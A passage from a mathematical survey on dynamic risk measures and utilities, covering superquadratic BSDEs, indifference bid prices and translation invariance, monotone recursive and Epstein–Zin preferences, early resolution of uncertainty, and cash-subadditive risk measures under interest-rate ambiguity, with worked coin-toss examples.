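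The quadratic limit comes from the penalty on strong, brief drifts. To shift the change in B over a short interval by k standard deviations, the adversary needs a drift of k divided by the square root of the interval's length. If the penalty rate is q²/(2γ), the total penalty is k²/(2γ), however short the interval. If the rate is instead f(q) = ⅔|q|^(3/2), whose conjugate is the cubic driver |z|³/3, the total penalty tends to zero as the interval shrinks. For a shift of ten standard deviations over an interval of length 10⁻¹⁴, it is less than 0.007, compared with 50 under the quadratic rate with γ = 1.

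This makes it possible to construct a payoff for which the BSDE has no bounded solution. The payoff is a bet that pays 1 unless B falls by an extreme amount in at least one of a sequence of ever shorter intervals approaching T. If the required falls are large enough, the bet pays with probability above 0.99. But at every date before T, infinitely many intervals remain, and the adversary can cause the required fall in a very short one with almost no penalty, so the bet's utility is zero until T. Delbaen, Hu and Bao show that no bounded solution of the BSDE can exceed the utility. A bounded solution would therefore be at most zero before T and, by continuity, at T as well, but at T it must equal the payoff, which is nearly always 1.

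If a bounded solution exists, there are infinitely many others, including some starting at each lower value. Such a solution can be constructed by starting below the original one and taking very large exposures for short times. The compensation g(−Z) then grows much faster than the random fluctuations, so the new solution catches up with the original before T. Approximation is also unreliable, because the limit of an increasing sequence of solutions need not be a solution. The utility remains well defined and time-consistent in all these cases, but the BSDE alone no longer determines it.

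Many payoffs avoid the difficulty. If X is a bounded, continuous function of B_T, or of the final value of a suitable diffusion driven by B, Delbaen, Hu and Bao prove that the BSDE has a solution even for a superquadratic driver. For a function of B_T, the date-t value is a function u(t, B_t) that solves

u_t + ½u_xx = g(−u_x), with u(T, x) equal to the payoff,

where the subscripts denote partial derivatives and solutions may be in a generalised (viscosity) sense. If the payoff is also Lipschitz, exactly one solution has bounded exposure, and it equals the utility. *A note on the existence of solutions to Markovian superquadratic BSDEs* (2012) considers unbounded payoffs of this kind.

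## Indifference prices: where translation invariance is needed

An agent can be time-consistent without being translation-invariant. The agent with square-root utility in the first section is an example, since her certainty equivalents are the same whether calculated in one step or two. But the most she would pay for a payoff can differ from its certainty equivalent, because paying reduces her wealth, and if her attitude to risk depends on her wealth, this changes what the payoff is worth to her. Cheridito and Kupper (2009) prove that, under mild conditions, buying prices calculated in one step and in two agree only if preferences are translation-invariant.

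### Bid prices and certainty equivalents

Let V be the payoff of everything the agent already owns, and let U_t represent her preferences at date t. In this section U_t need not be translation-invariant. Her certainty equivalent C_t(X) is the sure amount that she would like as much as X if she received either for free:

U_t(V + C_t(X)) = U_t(V + X).

Her indifference bid price b_t(X) is the most she can pay for X without losing utility:

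U_t(V + X − b_t(X)) = U_t(V).

Her ask price is the least she would accept for selling X, which is minus her bid price for −X. If U_t is translation-invariant, the cash amounts can be taken outside U_t in both equations, so C_t(X) and b_t(X) both equal U_t(V + X) − U_t(V). Otherwise C_t(X) and b_t(X) generally differ, because paying for X reduces the wealth she has when she values it.

Henderson and Hobson (2004), in *Utility Indifference Pricing*, credit Stewart Hodges and Anthony Neuberger with bringing certainty equivalents into a dynamic setting with trading. Indifference prices matter in incomplete markets. If trading can reproduce a payoff exactly, its indifference price is just the cost of doing so, whatever the agent's utility function. *Optimal Operation and Valuation of Electricity Storages in Intraday Markets* (2025) applies indifference pricing to batteries, calculating the highest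 rent an agent could pay for one without being worse off.

### An investor with logarithmic utility

Suppose an investor has 10 in cash, nothing else, and utility u(x) = log x. If she buys X after heads for a price b, she ends up with 14 − b or 10 − b. She is indifferent to the purchase when

(14 − b)(10 − b) = 10²,

so she bids 12 − √104, or about 1.802. After tails the condition is (20 − b)(12 − b) = 10², and she bids 5.230. At date 0 it involves all four payoffs,

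(14 − b)(10 − b)(20 − b)(12 − b) = 10⁴,

and she bids 3.397. But if we replace X by its date-1 prices, 1.802 and 5.230, she bids only 3.370 for the result.

| | After heads | After tails | Date 0, directly | Date 0, in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 1.832 | 5.492 | 3.539 | 3.539 |
| Bid price | 1.802 | 5.230 | 3.397 | 3.370 |
| Ask price | 2.198 | 6.770 | 4.841 | 4.742 |

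Her certainty equivalents agree because her preferences are time-consistent. To see why the bid prices do not, suppose she buys X today for 3.397. She then has 6.603 in cash at date 1, and at that wealth she values the remaining gamble the same as a sure 1.764 after heads or 5.348 after tails. Today she would also pay 3.397 for a contract that pays those two amounts.

The date-1 bid prices are instead calculated as if she still has 10 and pays only at date 1. After heads she pays 1.802 rather than 3.397, which leaves her richer and less averse to the gamble, so she bids more than 1.764. After tails she pays 5.230, which leaves her poorer, so she bids less than 5.348. The difference after tails is larger because the gamble there has twice the spread, so the two-step price is too low.

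Her bids can even rank payoffs differently from her preferences. Let Y pay 1.81 after heads and 5.24 after tails. At date 1 she bids about 0.01 more for Y than for X in either case, although she would rather be given X. At date 0 she bids 3.379 for Y, less than for X. The ranking of her bids reverses over time, as it did with expected shortfall. But nobody can exploit this to cause her a sure loss, because she trades according to her preferences, which are consistent.

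Logarithmic utility is defined only for positive wealth, whereas Cheridito and Kupper's theorem requires preferences over all payoffs, however negative. The example therefore illustrates the theorem without quite meeting its assumptions.

### The theorem

Cheridito and Kupper consider a finite tree in which every node before the final date has at least two branches. Preferences are time-consistent, continuous and local, and any improvement in any state raises utility. The theorem has two parts:

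- If the certainty equivalents are translation-invariant at every date from 1 onwards, then b_s(X) = b_s(b_t(X)) for every payoff X, all dates s before t and all holdings V.
- If the bid prices satisfy this equation for all holdings V, and date-1 preferences are loss-sensitive, then the certainty equivalents are translation-invariant at every date from 1 onwards.

Loss sensitivity means that, for any two payoffs, a large enough loss added to the first in any one state makes it no better than the second. Strictly monotone preferences with a concave U_t have this property. Expected utility has it if u(x) falls without limit as x does.

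Bid prices at fixed holdings are translation-invariant for any preferences, so the condition concerns certainty equivalents. An agent who will pay 3 for X will pay 8 for X plus 5 in cash, since she gets the extra 5 back. If she likes diversification, her bid prices are also concave. The logarithmic investor's bid prices at a wealth of 10 are therefore a monetary utility at each date. They are one of Weber's shortfall utilities, so they satisfy both of his weak consistency conditions and fail only the full recursion.

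To prove the first part, suppose the date-1 certainty equivalents are translation-invariant. They then equal the date-1 bid prices, so for any price p paid today, X − p is worth b_1(X) − p at date 1 in every state. By time consistency, the agent is indifferent today between X − p and b_1(X) − p, so the highest price she would pay today is the same for X and for b_1(X).

For the second part, Cheridito and Kupper consider the payoffs that would leave the agent just as well off today if she added them to her holdings V. By time consistency, these are the sums Y + Z in which Y is known tomorrow and leaves her indifferent today, and Z leaves her indifferent tomorrow when she holds V + Y. If bid prices are recursive, the same payoffs are also the sums Y + Z in which Y is as before and Z leaves her indifferent tomorrow when she holds only V. Both descriptions can be right only if receiving Y does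 not change which gambles leave her indifferent tomorrow.

The argument so far covers only amounts Y that leave her indifferent today. To extend it to a gain of 5 after heads, we pair the gain with a loss after tails that leaves her indifferent today to the combination. For the logarithmic investor this loss is 3.33, because 15 × 6.67 = 10². By locality, the loss after tails does not affect her choices after heads. If her prices were recursive for all holdings, she would bid the same for X after heads with 15 in cash as with 10, but she bids 1.867 with 15 and 1.802 with 10.

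The pairing needs another branch on which to put the loss, which the branching tree provides, and a loss large enough to offset the gain, which exists by loss sensitivity. If both coins landed at date 2 and no news arrived at date 1, the investor would bid 3.397 at either date, and her prices would be recursive despite her wealth effects.

### What remains free at date 0

The theorem does not require the date-0 certainty equivalent to be translation-invariant, because both ways of calculating a date-0 price apply the date-0 rule once, to an agent with the same holdings. They differ only in how they use the later rules.

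Suppose an agent values the second toss by its mean, then applies logarithmic utility to her resulting wealth at date 1. With 10 in cash, she bids 2 for X after heads and 6 after tails. At date 0 she bids 3.802, whether she prices X directly or in two steps. With 20 in cash she bids 3.900 at date 0, so her bid at that date still depends on her wealth. If the tree starts one toss earlier, this dependence is no longer allowed, because what was date 0 is then date 1.

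### Expected utility

For an agent with expected utility, where u is continuous, strictly increasing and unbounded below, the theorem implies that bid prices are recursive for all holdings exactly when u is linear or u(x) = a − b·exp(−γx) with b and γ positive. These forms give the mean and the entropic utility, respectively. By the first part of the theorem, a risk-seeking agent with u(x) = a + b·exp(γx) also has recursive prices, but the equivalence does not cover her because her utility is bounded below. Cheridito and Kupper obtain the same restriction on u for an agent who uses worst-case expected utility over a rectangular set of probabilities, if u is also concave.

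Gerber's result of 1974 on insurance premiums is a forerunner. His premium P for a risk S satisfies E[u(P − S)] = u(0), which makes it the ask price of an insurer with no other holdings. The wider class that Goovaerts and De Vylder studied shows how little it takes to break the recursion. For an increasing convex function v and a fixed share z between 0 and 1, their premium solves

E[v(S − zP)] = v((1 − z)P).

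At z = 0 this premium is a certainty equivalent, which is iterative for every v. At z = 1 it is a Gerber-type premium. They prove that for any positive z, however small, only linear and exponential functions v give an iterative premium. For any other v, the premium is therefore not iterative even if only a small part of it changes the wealth at which the insurer judges the risk.

These agents can only hold cash, but in most applications the agent can also trade in a market. Cheridito and Kupper show that translation-invariant preferences still give recursive prices when the agent can trade, even with trading costs and constraints, provided that the best trades are unique and vary continuously with the payoff. *Fully-dynamic risk-indifference pricing and no-good-deal bounds* (2017) proves a similar result for prices based on time-consistent risk measures.

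### Should wealth affect prices?

People seem to become less averse to a given gamble as they get richer. Guiso and Paiella (2008), in *Risk Aversion, Wealth, and Background Risk*, measured absolute risk aversion from the highest price that surveyed households said they would pay for a risky security. Risk aversion fell as the households' endowment rose, so Guiso and Paiella reject constant absolute risk aversion. Such survey evidence is imperfect, because people who take more risk also tend to end up richer when markets reward risk. Still, it is hard to believe that a household with 10 dollars and one with 10 million would bid the same for X. Henderson and Hobson call the exponential assumption strong for this reason, and add that a wealth-dependent price may be desirable, because what an investor will pay could well depend on the current state of her derivatives book.

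Under translation invariance, an agent's indifference price does not depend on her cash, but it can still depend on her risky holdings. For example, the entropic agent with γ = log 2 pays 1.607 for one contract on X, but only 0.301 for a second on the same coins. A trader with such preferences will charge more for a risk she already carries a lot of, regardless of how much money she has made or lost so far.

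A trading desk can benefit when its best trades do not depend on its current wealth. Buehler, Murray and Wood (2022), in *Deep Bellman Hedging*, use monetary utilities for this reason when they train a neural network to hedge any portfolio in any market state similar to those in its historical data. Their proof that the value function exists and is unique also relies on translation invariance and monotonicity. *Distributional Deep Hedging* describes the entropic hedge as having no memory, since an early loss does not change the trades that follow. The desk needs to know only its current position and the state of the market to run this hedge, while a hedge that optimises expected shortfall from the start must also track the accumulated profit or loss.

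The electricity-storage paper gives another practical reason. With exponential utility, pricing the battery requires solving only one optimisation problem. In general, the price changes the wealth at which the agent optimises, so one has to search for the price that leaves her indifferent.

A supervisor has a different reason to ignore cash. If a capital requirement depended on the owner's wealth, two banks with identical trading positions but different wealth would face different requirements, and a bank could change the requirement for a position by moving cash between subsidiaries. But these arguments apply poorly to a firm close to insolvency. Its past losses determine how much more it can lose, so a pricing rule that ignores them leaves out the information its managers need most.

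One might try to bring back changing attitudes by letting γ depend on the state of the market. Pirvu and Zhang (2011), in *Utility Indifference Pricing*, study an investor with exponential utility whose risk aversion differs between market regimes. The strategy that looks best to her at the start is one she will later want to abandon. They therefore price claims with equilibrium strategies, which she has no reason to leave later given how she will behave afterwards. This approach is close to Siniscalchi's consistent planning and gives up the time consistency that the theorem assumes.

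The conflict hardly matters for positions that are small relative to wealth. At a wealth of 10, the logarithmic investor's absolute risk aversion is 1/10, and the values an entropic agent with γ = 0.1 gives X are all within 0.04 of the investor's direct bids. At a wealth of 100, the investor bids 3.93 for X, and her one-step and two-step prices differ by less than 0.001. A firm could therefore set γ from its capital and revise it once a year. Its prices would be recursive within each year, and the inconsistencies at the revisions would be small unless its capital had changed a lot.

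## Consumption over many periods: translation invariance in utility units

The main objection to translation invariance in the last section was that people seem to bear a given gamble more easily as they get richer. If the agent consumes at every date, rather than receiving one final payoff, translation invariance follows from an assumption that does not involve cash. It then holds in units of utility, so her attitude to money can still depend on her wealth.

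Suppose the agent consumes c_0 today and follows an uncertain plan from tomorrow on. She values the whole plan h by

V(h) = u(c_0) + βI(V_1),

where u is her utility from consumption at a single date, β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V_1 is the value of the rest of the plan at date 1, which depends on what happens by then. The certainty equivalent I turns the uncertain V_1 into a sure amount of utility. It is monotone and leaves sure amounts unchanged. If I is the mean, the formula gives discounted expected utility, and if I has the penalty formula, it gives the dynamic variational preferences described earlier.

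Preferences of this form are called recursive. They are time-consistent because replacing a continuation with one that is at least as good after every shock cannot lower I. For a plan without uncertainty, V is lifetime utility, the sum u(c_0) + βu(c_1) + β²u(c_2) + …. For an uncertain plan, lifetime utility is random, with one value for each state.

### Better in every state

State monotonicity requires the agent to rank one plan at least as high as another if the first gives at least as much lifetime utility in every state. Many recursive preferences violate this condition, although it sounds hard to reject.

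An agent with β = ½ uses the square-root certainty equivalent I(V) = (E[√V])² to compare three plans. The table gives each plan's consumption in units of utility. A fair coin is flipped at date 1, and she consumes nothing after that date.

| Plan | Today | Tomorrow, heads or tails | Lifetime utility, heads or tails | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 or 0 | 7 or 5 | 5.500 |
| B | 0 | 14 or 10 | 7 or 5 | 5.958 |
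| C | 0 | 13.2 or 9.2 | 6.6 or 4.6 | 5.555 |

Plans A and B have the same lifetime utility in each state, but she prefers B. She also prefers C to A, although C leaves her 0.4 worse off whichever way the coin lands. Her certainty equivalent subtracts less for risk when a gamble comes on top of a large sure amount. Plan B moves the sure 5 from today to tomorrow, where discounting turns it into 10, so the same gamble seems less risky to her.

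The comparison of A and B also shows what I must satisfy. Consider any uncertain continuation V_1 and move k units of sure utility from today to tomorrow. They become k/β units, and lifetime utility stays the same in every state. Under state monotonicity the agent is therefore indifferent, so

k + βI(V_1) = βI(V_1 + k/β).

Dividing by β gives I(V_1 + m) = I(V_1) + m with m = k/β, which is translation invariance. The entropic certainty equivalent with γ = log 2 passes this test, since it gives both A and B the value 5.456.

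Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, characterise all infinite-horizon preferences that are recursive and monotone in this sense. The agent combines today's consumption c with a continuation value x through a function W(c, x), which need not be a sum of today's utility and tomorrow's value. As the *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"* (2017) explains, monotonicity leads to a system of equations relating W to the certainty equivalent. Solving it shows that one can always rescale utility so that the certainty equivalent is translation-invariant.

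One solution is W(c, x) = u(c) + b(c)x, where the discount factor b may depend on consumption. If b varies, moving utility between dates also changes the scale of the gamble, so by the argument above I must also scale in proportion. Uzawa–Epstein preferences, which combine such a discount factor with the mean, satisfy both requirements. Risk-sensitive preferences, which use the entropic certainty equivalent with a constant β, also belong to the class.

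### A second way to value the same plan

State monotonicity also gives the agent a rule for valuing the whole plan at once. Two plans with the same lifetime utility in every state must have the same value, so V depends only on lifetime utility. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, therefore write

V(h) = I_0( u(h_0) + βu(h_1) + β²u(h_2) + … ),

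where I_0 is a date-0 certainty equivalent for the entire random sum. It is translation-invariant too. If today's utility rises by k, lifetime utility rises by k in every state, and the recursive formula shows that V rises by k. Marinacci and colleagues extend this to larger amounts by spreading them over several dates, and to infinite plans by continuity.

They first assume that the agent faces the same kind of uncertainty in every period and learns nothing about later shocks from earlier ones, as if she drew from a new urn each time. The one-step rule I is then the same at every node. When they allow learning, the certainty equivalents may change with the history of shocks, but each remains translation-invariant.

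The two rules must agree. Let ξ be the lifetime utility of a plan that gives zero utility today, and let ξ^s be what remains uncertain of it once the first shock is known to be s, with later shocks still arriving at their original dates. Then

I_0(ξ) = βI( (1/β) I_0(ξ^s) ),

where I acts on the uncertainty about s. The factor 1/β converts the inner value from today's utility units into tomorrow's, and the outer β converts the result back. Marinacci and colleagues call this equation generalised rectangularity. If both rules are means, it is the tower property. If both are worst cases over sets of probabilities, it is equivalent to the rectangularity condition of Epstein and Schneider, and for variational preferences the no-gain condition implies it.

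In the running example, let X be an amount of utility received at date 2, with β = ½ and the entropic I with γ = log 2. At date 1 the agent applies I to the second toss and discounts once, getting ½·0.913 = 0.456 after heads and ½·2.994 = 1.497 after tails. Applying I to these two numbers and discounting again gives 0.442. I_0 gives the same value to the lifetime utilities 1, 0, 2.5 and 0.5.

Every translation-invariant I determines exactly one I_0, though I_0 may have no closed formula. Marinacci and colleagues prove this with a contraction argument, which also provides a way to compute I_0 numerically. Conversely, an experimenter who knows I_0 can test for dynamic consistency by checking whether any one-step rule solves the equation. No rule does for the earlier agent who believed in a single coin of unknown bias, because the rule that fits her bets on one toss undervalues her bet that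 two tosses differ.

### Which models of ambiguity survive

Translation invariance of I_0 means that the agent's aversion to ambiguity does not change when her utility rises by the same amount in every state. Suppose she also has a taste for hedging, Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion. By the lemma in the first section, I_0 and I are then concave, so both have the penalty formula. Monotone recursive preferences with this kind of ambiguity aversion must therefore be variational:

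V(h) = u(h_0) + β min over q of { E_q[V_1] + c(q) },

where q runs over the probabilities of the next shock. This is a stronger case for variational utilities than convenience. An economist who wants recursion, state monotonicity and a taste for hedging has no other model to choose from.

Smooth ambiguity preferences are a popular alternative to worst-case rules. The agent has a belief μ about which probability measure p is correct, and her certainty equivalent is

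φ⁻¹( E_μ[ φ(E_p[V_1]) ] ).

A concave φ makes her dislike uncertainty about the mean. Marinacci and colleagues prove that if both the date-0 rule and the one-step rule have this form, φ must be linear or exponential in each. The proof assumes, roughly, that the payoffs of some bets depend only on which measure is correct. For such bets, the rule is an ordinary certainty equivalent with utility function φ, so translation invariance restricts φ just as it restricted u for law-invariant utilities. With φ(x) = √x, for example, C would again rank above A.

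### Utility is not money

None of this determines u. Suppose u(c) = log c, and the agent applies the entropic certainty equivalent with γ = 1 to utility. Her certainty equivalent in money for consumption tomorrow is then 1/E[1/c], the harmonic mean. If she has 10 and also receives the gamble after heads in the running example, she will consume 14 or 10, which she values the same as a sure 11.67. The gamble is therefore worth 1.67 to her. If she has 100, the same gamble is worth 1.96, close to its mean of 2.

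Adding a constant to log c multiplies consumption by a constant. Translation invariance in utility therefore requires her certainty equivalent for 140 or 100 to be ten times the one for 14 or 10, which most economists would find much more plausible than indifference to wealth. It also requires her aversion to ambiguity to be constant in utility units, which is more restrictive because it excludes Xue's agents with decreasing aversion. Marinacci and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants such agents in a recursive model should weaken state monotonicity.

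They suggest state-time monotonicity, which requires an agent to weakly prefer one plan to another only if it gives at least as much utility at every date in every state. Plan A gives more than C today and less tomorrow, so this weaker condition lets the square-root agent rank them either way. It does not restrict her attitude to ambiguity.

When there is only one final payoff, the two conditions coincide, and the argument for translation invariance no longer applies because there is no earlier consumption to move across the coin toss. Expected utility is then time-consistent for any increasing utility function, as with the square-root agent of the first section. Some models are still restricted. Marinacci and colleagues cite a result of Savochkin and colleagues that, for smooth ambiguity preferences, recursion alone forces φ to be linear or exponential when news has two possible outcomes.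 But for single payoffs in general, translation invariance needs another justification, such as capital requirements or recursive indifference prices.

### Epstein–Zin preferences

Much of macroeconomics and finance uses recursive preferences that violate state monotonicity. In the form introduced by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin in 1989, and similarly by Philippe Weil, the agent's value at date t is

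U_t = ( C_t^ρ + β( E_t[U_{t+1}^α] )^(ρ/α) )^(1/ρ),

where C_t is consumption. The parameter ρ governs how willing she is to shift consumption between dates, with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). Her relative risk aversion is 1 − α. Discounted expected utility is the case α = ρ, where each number is the reciprocal of the other, so an agent who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption over time. With two parameters, an economist can fit the two attitudes separately.

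To compare this with the earlier recursion, take ρ > 0 and let V = U^ρ. Then

V_t = C_t^ρ + βI(V_{t+1}), with I(V) = ( E[V^(α/ρ)] )^(ρ/α).

At α = ρ/2 this power formula is the square-root certainty equivalent, so the agent who preferred C to A has Epstein–Zin preferences. The formula is translation-invariant only if α = ρ. As ρ tends to zero (with suitable scaling), u becomes logarithmic and I entropic, and state monotonicity holds again. Bommier and colleagues therefore exclude several, but not all, of the Epstein–Zin and Weil models.

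The two attitudes can be separated without giving up monotonicity. Under risk-sensitive preferences, for example, raising γ makes the agent more averse to risk without changing how she ranks sure streams. Epstein–Zin preferences add proportionality, which means that doubling consumption everywhere never changes a ranking, whatever ρ and α are. This property is very useful in models of a growing economy, and risk-sensitive preferences have it only if u is logarithmic.

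Monotonicity also has practical benefits. *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings* (Bommier and Le Grand, 2019) studies infinitely long-lived agents with uncertain income and known interest rates. With monotone recursive preferences, more risk-averse agents always save more, even if borrowing limits may bind.

### Wanting to know early

A recursive agent may care about when uncertainty resolves even if she cannot use the information. Let the square-root agent receive a sure 5 at date 1 and a gamble on 4 or 0 at date 2, again in utility units with β = ½. If the coin lands at date 2, the plan is worth ½(5 + ½·1) = 2.75. If it lands at date 1, she applies I to 7 or 5 and gets 2.98. In general, she is indifferent to the timing of such a gamble only if

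I(k + βX) = k + βI(X),

which requires translation invariance and, for a concave I, proportional scaling. Monotone preferences can therefore involve a taste for early news as well. The entropic agent valued X at 0.442 when the coins landed one after the other, but she values it at 0.584 if both land at date 1. With a coherent I, she would be indifferent between early and late news about a single gamble like this one.

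Epstein–Zin preferences favour early resolution of risk when α < ρ, and how much people would give up for it has become a test of these preferences. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) review the debate in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*. They cite a calculation by Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki for the long-run risk model of Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, a leading model of asset prices. Consumers in that model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early, although the information would be of no practical use to them.

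Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, measured this premium in a laboratory in Berlin. They rewarded their 61 participants, mostly students, with time on YouTube instead of money, because anyone can plan better by knowing her income early. In two 90-minute sessions, participants watched videos except when they had to do a tedious task of moving sliders on a screen. The sessions took place one week and five weeks after participants made their choices.

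Each participant chose one option from each of several pairs. In both options, a coin toss decided whether the last session would contain 5 or 85 minutes of work. She tossed the coin on the day of the choice under one option and at the start of the last session under the other. The amount of work in the middle session was fixed for the early toss and varied for the late one, so her choices showed how much video time she would give up to learn the result early.

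On average, participants gave up 4.52% of their expected viewing time, or about four minutes. The median was zero. About 59% had a premium below 2%, so they were roughly indifferent, while about 15% had a premium above 10%. Nobody had a strong preference for late news.

Meissner and Pfeiffer also estimated α, β and ρ from separate choices that did not vary the timing of news. For the group, α and ρ were both 0.708, and equal values correspond to expected utility, which implies indifference to timing. They then predicted each participant's premium from her own parameters, but the predictions were not significantly related to the measured premiums (the slope was −0.18, where a perfect fit would give 1). The journal version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports an average premium of around 5% and a negative correlation between predicted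 and measured premiums. According to Kubler and colleagues, roughly 40% of the participants in that version were indifferent to timing.

The sample was small, and results from a few minutes of video over five weeks may not apply well to risks to a lifetime's consumption. The lack of a link between the parameters and the premium is stronger evidence against Epstein–Zin preferences than the size of the premium, because the formula has no separate parameter for attitude to timing. However, the experiment did not test state monotonicity, and the risk-sensitive agent's preference for early news also follows from her other parameters.

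Kubler and colleagues ask what an economist must give up to have indifference to timing and still separate risk preference from time preference. They use a model that Selden and Stux introduced in 1978, in which the agent replaces the uncertain consumption at each future date with its certainty equivalent as seen today, then adds up the discounted utilities of these equivalents. This sum does not depend on when she learns about her consumption, but she is generally time-inconsistent.

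If an investor has constant elasticity of intertemporal substitution and constant relative risk aversion, her choices are time-consistent exactly when the certainty equivalent of her portfolio's return is the same at every node of a given date. She then saves and invests exactly as an Epstein–Zin agent would, but she would not give up consumption to get news early. When returns violate the condition, inconsistency lowers her welfare, though often not by much. In a calibrated example with relative risk aversion of 10, the loss is about 1% of welfare for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% for an elasticity of 1.5.

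## Uncertain interest rates: when cash cannot be added freely

In the last section, a known discount factor β converted tomorrow's utility into today's. Translation invariance in money similarly requires the agent to know the rate at which she can exchange money today for money at maturity, because adding m to the payoff at maturity must add m to its value today.

The first section avoided the problem by stating every amount in units of one cash account. This still works when interest is random, although a contract for a fixed 100 dollars pays a random number of account units. The method fails when the agent does not know how to discount, or when she borrows and lends at different rates. El Karoui and Ravanelli (2007), in *Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity*, add that discounting a position before measuring its risk mixes the position's own risk with interest rate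 risk, and she would hedge the two in different markets.

Suppose that a traded bond paying one dollar at maturity has price B today, and that the agent values λ of these bonds at λB for every λ, positive or negative. El Karoui and Ravanelli show that she can then calculate in dollars at maturity and multiply by B, and translation invariance holds at both dates. Their weaker axiom is for cases where no such bond exists.

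### The weaker axiom

A utility is cash-subadditive if adding a sure amount m ≥ 0 at maturity raises today's value by at most m:

U(X + m) ≤ U(X) + m.

For the risk measure ρ = −U, the condition is ρ(X + m) ≥ ρ(X) − m. Equivalently, taking away m lowers the value by at most m. The axiom excludes negative interest rates, which several central banks have set, because under such rates a dollar at maturity is worth more than a dollar today.

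Suppose the agent knows only that the discount factor for each period lies between 0.9 and 1, and she assumes the worst. A certain payment of 100 due to her in two periods is worth 0.9 · 0.9 · 100 = 81, because heavy discounting is the worst case for someone who is owed money. If she instead owes 100 at that date, the worst case is no discounting, so she values the debt at −100. Receiving an extra 100 at that date therefore adds 81 to her valuation if she starts with nothing and 100 if she starts with the debt, so no single bond price matches both increases.

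Someone who owns 100 and owes 100 on the same date has to net them before valuing them, because together they are worth 0, but their separate values add up to −19.

Uncertainty about interest rates hardly matters over a bank's ten-day horizon, but for a pension fund it can dominate everything else. If yearly discount factors range from 0.96 to 0.99, a sure 100 in thirty years is worth 29, while a debt of 100 due then counts as −74.

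Robert Jarrow proposed measuring a firm's insolvency risk by the price of a put option, which is the discounted mean of the firm's losses. The negative of this price is a cash-subadditive utility, and it does not increase when a firm that never makes a loss receives more cash.

### Every value needs two dates

A translation-invariant agent values a sure m at m whenever it is due. Without that identity we have to say when a payoff is due, so let U_{s,t}(X) be the value at date s of a payoff due at date t. The recursion becomes

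U_{0,2}(X) = U_{0,1}(U_{1,2}(X)).

In the example, 100 at date 2 is worth 90 at date 1, and 90 at date 1 is worth 81 today. If the agent applied her two-period rule to the 90, she would discount three times in total and get 72.9. In *Fully-dynamic risk measures*, Di Nunno and Rosazza Gianin (2023) use the term "horizon risk" for the danger of applying a rule that does not suit the position's horizon. For values that solve backward equations, *Cash non-additive risk measures* (2024) shows that the horizon makes no difference if the driver is zero whenever the exposure is zero. Interest on sure amounts violates this condition.

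Consistent rankings also no longer imply the recursion. The first section's proof that the two are equivalent used U_t(m) = m, which need not hold here. Mastrogiacomo and Rosazza Gianin (2015), in an earlier paper also called *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures*, prove that the recursion still implies consistent rankings and give a counterexample to the converse. Suppose an agent values every position at −0.8 times its expected loss, whatever the maturity. Her rankings are consistent, because by the tower property a higher expected loss at every node tomorrow means a higher expected loss today. But the recursion fails, because she values a sure debt of 100 at −80 directly and at −64 in two steps. In the rest of this section, time consistency means the recursion.

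Payment dates matter too. Suppose the agent with discount factors between 0.9 and 1 receives 100 at date 1 and owes 100 at date 2. The debt counts as −100 at date 1, so the two payments cancel. If she instead pays 100 at date 1 and receives 100 at date 2, the later payment is worth only 90 at date 1, so the stream is worth −10. Beiglböck and colleagues show that under translation invariance, only the total of the discounted payments counts. They leave open which cash-subadditive rules satisfy adapted law invariance.

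### When the worst discount is chosen

If the agent buys X on credit and owes 4 at date 2, her payoff X − 4 is 0 or −4 after heads and 6 or −2 after tails. She trusts that the coins are fair and is unsure only about the discount. The value of X − 4 depends on when the adversary has to choose the discount.

| When the adversary chooses | After heads | After tails | Date 0, directly | Date 0, in two steps |
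|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole remaining discount, at the date of valuation | −2 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Each period's factor, at the start of that period | −2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Whole discount, after seeing the payoff | −2 | 1.7 | −0.285 | −0.235 |

If the adversary must fix the whole discount at date 0, he can't do any harm, because the mean payoff is zero. If he chooses period by period, he discounts the second period after tails but not after heads. If he chooses with hindsight, he can discount the 6 by a factor of 0.81 and leave both losses undiscounted.

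Only the period-by-period rule is time-consistent. El Karoui and Ravanelli make the same comparison in continuous time, for an interest rate that may move between two bounds. Taking the worst rate at each moment gives a time-consistent value, which is never lower than the value found by taking the worst total discount in hindsight. The hindsight value is generally not time-consistent.

### Discounted probabilities

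The penalty formula survives, with one change. To derive it, El Karoui and Ravanelli add one extra state to the model. Let (X, x) be a contract that pays X in the ordinary states and x in the extra one, and define

Û(X, x) = U(X − x) + x.

Adding m to both payments raises Û by exactly m, so Û is translation-invariant. To be a monetary utility, Û must also not fall when x rises, which means that taking an amount away from a payoff can lower U by at most that amount. Û is therefore a monetary utility exactly when U satisfies this weaker axiom, called cash-subadditivity.

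If U is concave, Û has the usual penalty formula with ordinary probabilities. Setting x = 0 removes the extra state from the mean but not from the total probability, so the ordinary states may have a total probability below one. One can interpret the missing probability as a discount, or as the probability that the other party defaults and pays nothing.

If Z is the density of such a discounted probability relative to P, the formula is

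U_{s,t}(X) = min over Z of { E[ZX | F_s] + c_{s,t}(Z) },

where Z ≥ 0 and E[Z | F_s] ≤ 1. Under translation invariance, every Z with a finite penalty has E[Z | F_s] = 1.

The smallest penalty is now

c_{s,t}(Z) = sup over X of { U_{s,t}(X) − E[ZX | F_s] }.

The earlier formula used only the set of acceptable payoffs, but this set no longer determines the utility. In the example, the agent values a sure 100 due in one period at 90, but she accepts a payoff due then exactly when its mean is non-negative, as she would if she did not discount.

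For one period of the example, the penalty is zero if Z is a constant between 0.9 and 1, and infinite otherwise. If Z = 0.85, for example, a sure payoff k > 0 is worth 0.9k, which exceeds 0.85k by 0.05k. This difference grows without limit as k grows, so the penalty is infinite.

### The infimal cocycle property

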